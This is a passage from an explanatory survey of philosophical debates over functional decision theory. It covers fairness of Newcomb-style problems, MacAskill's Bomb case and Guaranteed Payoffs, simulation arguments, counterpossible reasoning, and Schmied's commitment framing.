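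Schwarz therefore replies that it isn't clear whether FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how we measure success. An engineer building a selfish agent to prosper over its lifetime should consider which problems the agent will meet, and Schwarz grants that in a world like ours such an agent might do better with FDT. But he prefers to compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits that he cannot prove that this measure is right.

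MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for switching between several measures of how well a decision theory does, including average winnings over repeated trials, expected utility, and what theories achieve "in practice". He thinks they are most often asking which decision procedure is best for an agent to run. CDT and EDT instead address which act is right. The best procedure also depends on the circumstances. For example, if MacAskill knew what was in the opaque box and his daughter didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because the boxes would already be filled and she could only lose money by leaving the thousand.

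MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts and to characters. On this view, it is right to be the sort of person who pays the driver, even though paying is the wrong act. Unlike Parfit, he doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and only the act is irrational.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski offers a more exact measure, expected utility calculated from the probabilities held before any observation. Updateless agents rank policies this way. Anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and the calculation should include how likely that is. MacAskill objects that this measure would have him eat an avocado sandwich because he once expected to prefer avocado, even after he has tasted both avocado and hummus and found that he prefers hummus. Demski correctly replies that the policy "eat whichever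 I turn out to like" scores higher by the earlier probabilities than "eat avocado regardless", so the measure does let people learn from experience.

One-boxing comes out $979,010 ahead by Demski's measure. But a causal theorist will reject this measure because it is based on the chances before the agent looked, and she denies that those chances matter once the agent can see the million.

### Fair problems

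Any theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet and does very well if a predictor rewards only its followers. They therefore claim superiority for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is fair by this standard because it responds to what the agent will choose, not to how she reaches that choice.

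Greene similarly argues that a problem counts against a theory only if its rewards make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. Poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment, for example, wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Greene also rejects the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so.

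Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the box, which the agent cannot control. He also describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000 and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this case less fair than the original.

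Yudkowsky and Soares's definition does exclude the Revenge demon's problem, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. But the exclusion then depends heavily on where one dilemma ends and another begins. In the transparent problem, an agent who finds B empty is poorer because of what she would have done on seeing it full. FDT's defenders must count this as behaviour in the same dilemma, and the behaviour the Revenge demon asks about as behaviour in another. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied more practically that people constantly reward those they expect to be trustworthy, while demons who punish one-boxers are rare. This may be a good reason to become trustworthy, but it makes FDT's advantage depend on what the world is like.

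Greene traces the disagreement to what each side is testing. He compares decision theory to experimental science, where a researcher varies one thing and observes the effect on another. If the researcher varies the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If she varies the theory the agent follows and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more. Greene favours testing theories because he thinks it would be odd if being rational made people worse at getting what they want, given equal luck, ability and accuracy of belief.

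But his test gives FDT only limited support. On the causal version, the experiment begins when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory cannot have influenced it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. Even then, FDT recommends one-boxing, provided the forecast came from an accurate model of her decision process.

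## Is it a mistake to leave behind money that the agent can see?

Critics of FDT can grant that one-boxers end up richer and still object that an FDT agent who sees the million knowingly picks the smaller sum. Schwarz thinks that how she came to have her options doesn't affect which one she should take. In his example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1, and he rarely misjudges which victims will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because such a blackmailer seldom threatens people who would refuse. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks, since you have already received the threat and can't choose to avoid it. He calls both this advice and one-boxing in front of a full box insane, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

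### Certainty, and a box with a bomb in it

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would give her, she should take the act that gives her the most. An agent who sees that B is full is certain of both payoffs, so under this principle she should take both boxes. FDT violates the principle because it recommends taking only B.

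A careful reasoner might never be certain that the box in front of her is full, in which case the principle would not apply. MacAskill answers that anything she counts as evidence has probability 1 for her, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would work as well. A greater difficulty is that the principle also implies that a selfish hitchhiker should not pay the driver once she is safe in the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay, for reasons other than promises or gratitude, must reject the principle.

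MacAskill's Bomb case makes rejecting it harder. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so her reputation doesn't matter. Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take Left despite the bomb, because if her algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same and Left would be empty.

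Suppose she values her life at *L* dollars. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left even when she sees a bomb has an expected cost of *L* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, while a policy of paying when she sees a bomb costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore better unless *L* is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If she refused to put any finite price on her life, she could never cross a road to save money either.

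Demski replied in the comments that, by the probabilities the agent held before she looked, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that she does better by taking Left than by taking Right. Objecting that she burns, Demski argued, is like calling a good bet foolish because it lost. Demski added that MacAskill needs those earlier probabilities to describe the case, since the predictor's error rate is part of the story. If the story said only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right.

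But the agent can still pay $100 and live, whereas a gambler has no choice to make once the dice have fallen. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying the debt. Demski claimed only that there is a coherent sense in which taking Left is optimal. Someone who thinks the earlier probabilities are out of date can accept that claim and still pay the $100.

Bomb is a harsher test of FDT than the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent who would one-box sees a full box B in 99 games out of 100, and one-boxing then makes her a millionaire. An agent who would take Left hardly ever sees a bomb, but when she does, taking Left kills her. A full box is also good evidence that the agent will one-box, while a visible bomb is overwhelming evidence that she will take Right. Even if she had been 99.9% sure that she would take Left, after seeing the bomb she should put the odds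 against taking Left at about 10²¹ to one.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case closer in structure to the boxes. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if it expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. According to FDT, you should cut off the leg when the thirty years have passed. Nobody can dismiss this choice as a fluke, because people with that policy nearly always wake up and face it. Someone who values being awake far more than a leg would still choose the policy in advance, just as she would choose to pay the driver. The case shows how much she can lose by following FDT after she has received the benefit.

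### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. Wei Dai pointed out in another comment that this changes what an updateless theory recommends, and presumed that the same is true of FDT. Suppose the simulated agent saw no bomb in Left. She would take Left, so the predictor would leave it empty. A real agent who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor has made an error, which happens once in 10²⁴ predictions, and that its forecast didn't depend on what she does when she sees a bomb. She should pay the $100, and updateless theories recommend this too. For the same reason, an FDT agent takes both boxes when B is empty.

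This reply doesn't help with a full box B, because the predictor's rule is explicitly about what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. Bomb can also easily be changed so that the reply fails there too. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied has the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. FDT then does recommend taking the deadly box.

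If the simulated agent does see a bomb, an agent who sees one may not be able to tell whether she is real. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* uses this point to dispute MacAskill's claim that she takes Left in full knowledge that she will burn. It argues that she might be the simulated agent, whose choice of Left leads to an empty box and saves $100. The essay compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. If that person takes a box there, she wins $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, an average gain of $4,950. She can't tell which room she is in, so it doesn't help her to ask what she should do "if it was tails".

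Even a causal agent would accept this defence of one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem if she cares how much money the real agent gets. If she is the simulated agent, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill B, which gains the real agent about $980,000 on average. If she is the real agent, one-boxing loses $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if the chance that she is simulated exceeds about 0.1%. If she gives the simulated and real occasions equal weight, that chance is at least a half.

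In Bomb, the same causal reasoning supports whichever choice the agent expects to make. If she expects to take Right, the real agent will almost certainly see a bomb too, so there is an even chance that she is real, and she should pay to take Right. If she expects to take Left, a real agent would see a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly simulated and should take Left.

Dai noted that the defence also depends on whom the agent cares about. A purely selfish agent could reason that if she is simulated, her choice doesn't matter to her because she will cease to exist as soon as she makes it, and if she is real, Left will kill her. So she chooses Right and pays, and by the same reasoning she takes both full boxes. Updateless theories can't represent this kind of selfishness, because they rank whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thought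 this was acceptable for an AI, since there seems to be no reason to build one with such values, but a possible problem for humans, who plausibly have them. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but didn't know how to answer a selfish person who had made no such commitment and now chose Right.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects this defence by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she is real. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong replied that if she can tell she is real, that may influence her choice and make the simulation a poor guide to it. But a predictor need not run a simulation. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* imagines one that carefully analyses her brain instead. She then has no particular reason to think she is simulated,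 yet FDT still seems to recommend Left. For the boxes, FDT's calculation uses the probabilities she held before she looked, and it doesn't assume that she might be simulated. FDT's defenders therefore have to justify using those probabilities.

### Supposing what cannot be true

When an FDT agent considers taking both full boxes, she imagines a world that contradicts what she sees. That world also contradicts mathematics, because her function can only return what it does return.

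Schwarz points out that when mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply that box B is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill worries instead that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have laws of nature so unlike ours that it would contain no atoms and nothing of value.

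The supposition also disrupts the agent's probabilities. Schwarz explains that she should remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms imply that her supposition is false, so her probabilities are inconsistent by the ordinary rules. Demski replied that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, goes a long way towards solving this problem. So far, however, it only provides a way for an agent to treat her own output as evidence, which is closer to EDT than to FDT. Demski considered the missing theory a grave problem, one that would seem damning if any rival theory could avoid it.

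Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT can't avoid impossible suppositions either. In a deterministic world, an agent whose decision function returns "one box" can't take two, so a causal agent who imagines her act changing while her function stays the same is imagining something impossible. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. He says that when they ask what would happen if she one-boxed, they suppose that her decision function outputs one-boxing too. He adds that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and the philosopher Brian Skyrms don't need impossible suppositions to evaluate ordinary options.

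Demski also defended the comparison by arguing that physics is mathematics, so imagining a different physical event means imagining different mathematics. A commenter answered that we can ask how a physical system would behave if its state suddenly changed, and that this question has a well-defined answer. Demski then withdrew the argument.

In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied says that academic theories have the agent imagine only situations she could still bring about by choosing them, while FDT has her imagine making her own present situation impossible. A commenter replied that a causal agent in a deterministic world also considers acts she won't perform, and rules them out by choosing. The commenter is right that both theories eliminate possibilities, but they eliminate different ones, and the critics object to that difference. When a causal agent sees that B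 is full, it is full in every possibility she considers.

### Which function is she running?

FDT also needs a fact about which systems compute the agent's function, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function as ours if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. MacAskill argues that only our interpretation can settle which function it computes, and likewise whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm. If any interpretation is allowed, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

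A commenter on LessWrong proposed that two systems compute the same function, in the sense that matters, if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The foreign calculator passes this test regardless of what its minus sign means. The commenter admitted that the test works only for programs that take enough effort to run for the help to be noticeable, but an agent who is still deciding doesn't yet know her own output. She can assume that it is "one-box" and deduce what the predictor would have written, in whatever notation it used. This also partly answers Schwarz, because she is reasoning from a supposition she hasn't yet refuted. This answer won't help if she can prove beforehand what she will choose.

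The test is less useful when the predictor has only a rough model of the agent. Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is no fact about what such a model would have output if the agent's function had returned something else. She might instead use statistics to ask what she would expect the predictor to have done if she learned that she was disposed to one-box. But this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose a predictor checks only for a gene that makes people likely to two-box. Learning that she would one-box suggests that she lacks the gene and that B is full, so on this version she should one-box. FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations, as it does when it recommends smoking despite the lesion.

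MacAskill makes the same point with a different case. A predictor could do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It wouldn't be modelling anyone's algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing, even though one-boxing was supposed to be the theory's great attraction. Many cases lie between a crude regularity like this and a full model of the agent, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the agent's best choice would switch abruptly at some point between them. Demski replied that every theory that compares expected values has such switching points, and that it isn't clear an agent should one-box when the prediction is this crude.

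### Ranking policies without impossibilities

An agent who chooses a policy by the probabilities she held beforehand may not need impossible suppositions, and Demski argues that she doesn't need them in Bomb. We can draw the problem as a game tree for one player, with chance determining whether the predictor errs, and find the strategy with the highest average payoff from the start. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from every later point in the tree. Guaranteed Payoffs requires the same at the last step, where the agent can see everything, and FDT drops this requirement.

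The boxes work the same way. Someone who one-boxes only when B is full does far better on average than someone who always two-boxes, and people of both kinds could exist. Schwarz himself asks why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, since this supposition isn't impossible. It would be enough to recommend one-boxing when the predictor has studied her in particular, but it wouldn't explain how her choice could be linked to that of a stranger who happens to compute the same function, which FDT is meant to explain. If she treats being that kind of agent merely as evidence, she also runs into the problem with the gene and the lesion.

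The case for one-boxing in front of a full box can therefore be made without counterpossibles. It still depends on the earlier probabilities, so it doesn't answer the objection from Guaranteed Payoffs.

### Keeping a commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied suggests treating such choices as loyalty to one's past self. An agent makes one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. She then pays the driver, leaves the thousand dollars and, in Schmied's version of Bomb, takes the deadly box. She needn't believe that she is changing the past or that these acts are rational. Schmied leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory, and uses "commitment theory" for the study of how an agent can bind her future self to act irrationally. She can make the general commitment before she has heard of the boxes,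 which she couldn't do with a resolution about that particular problem.

Dai objected that this gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a more elegant view, that we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, and that the proposal was meant to make conversations easier and was not Schmied's own position. A reader of Schmied's blog thought there was a simpler explanation. On this view, the rational algorithm to choose in Newcomb problems doesn't output the rational act, just as the moral rules with the best consequences sometimes require an act whose own consequences are worse. Schmied disagreed, and holds that the act that looks irrational at the moment of choice is correct.

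The commitment also has to be worth making. Schwarz doubts that it is, because a demon like the one in Newcomb's Revenge would punish people who had bound themselves to one-box. And the commitment has to be strong enough to last. In an alternative ending that a commenter wrote for Schmied's story, the agent sees the bomb, concludes that the predictor knew her resolve would fail, and takes the glitter. A full box B would suggest instead that the predictor expected her to keep her commitment. But someone who never made the commitment may also find B full, and under commitment theory she has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind.
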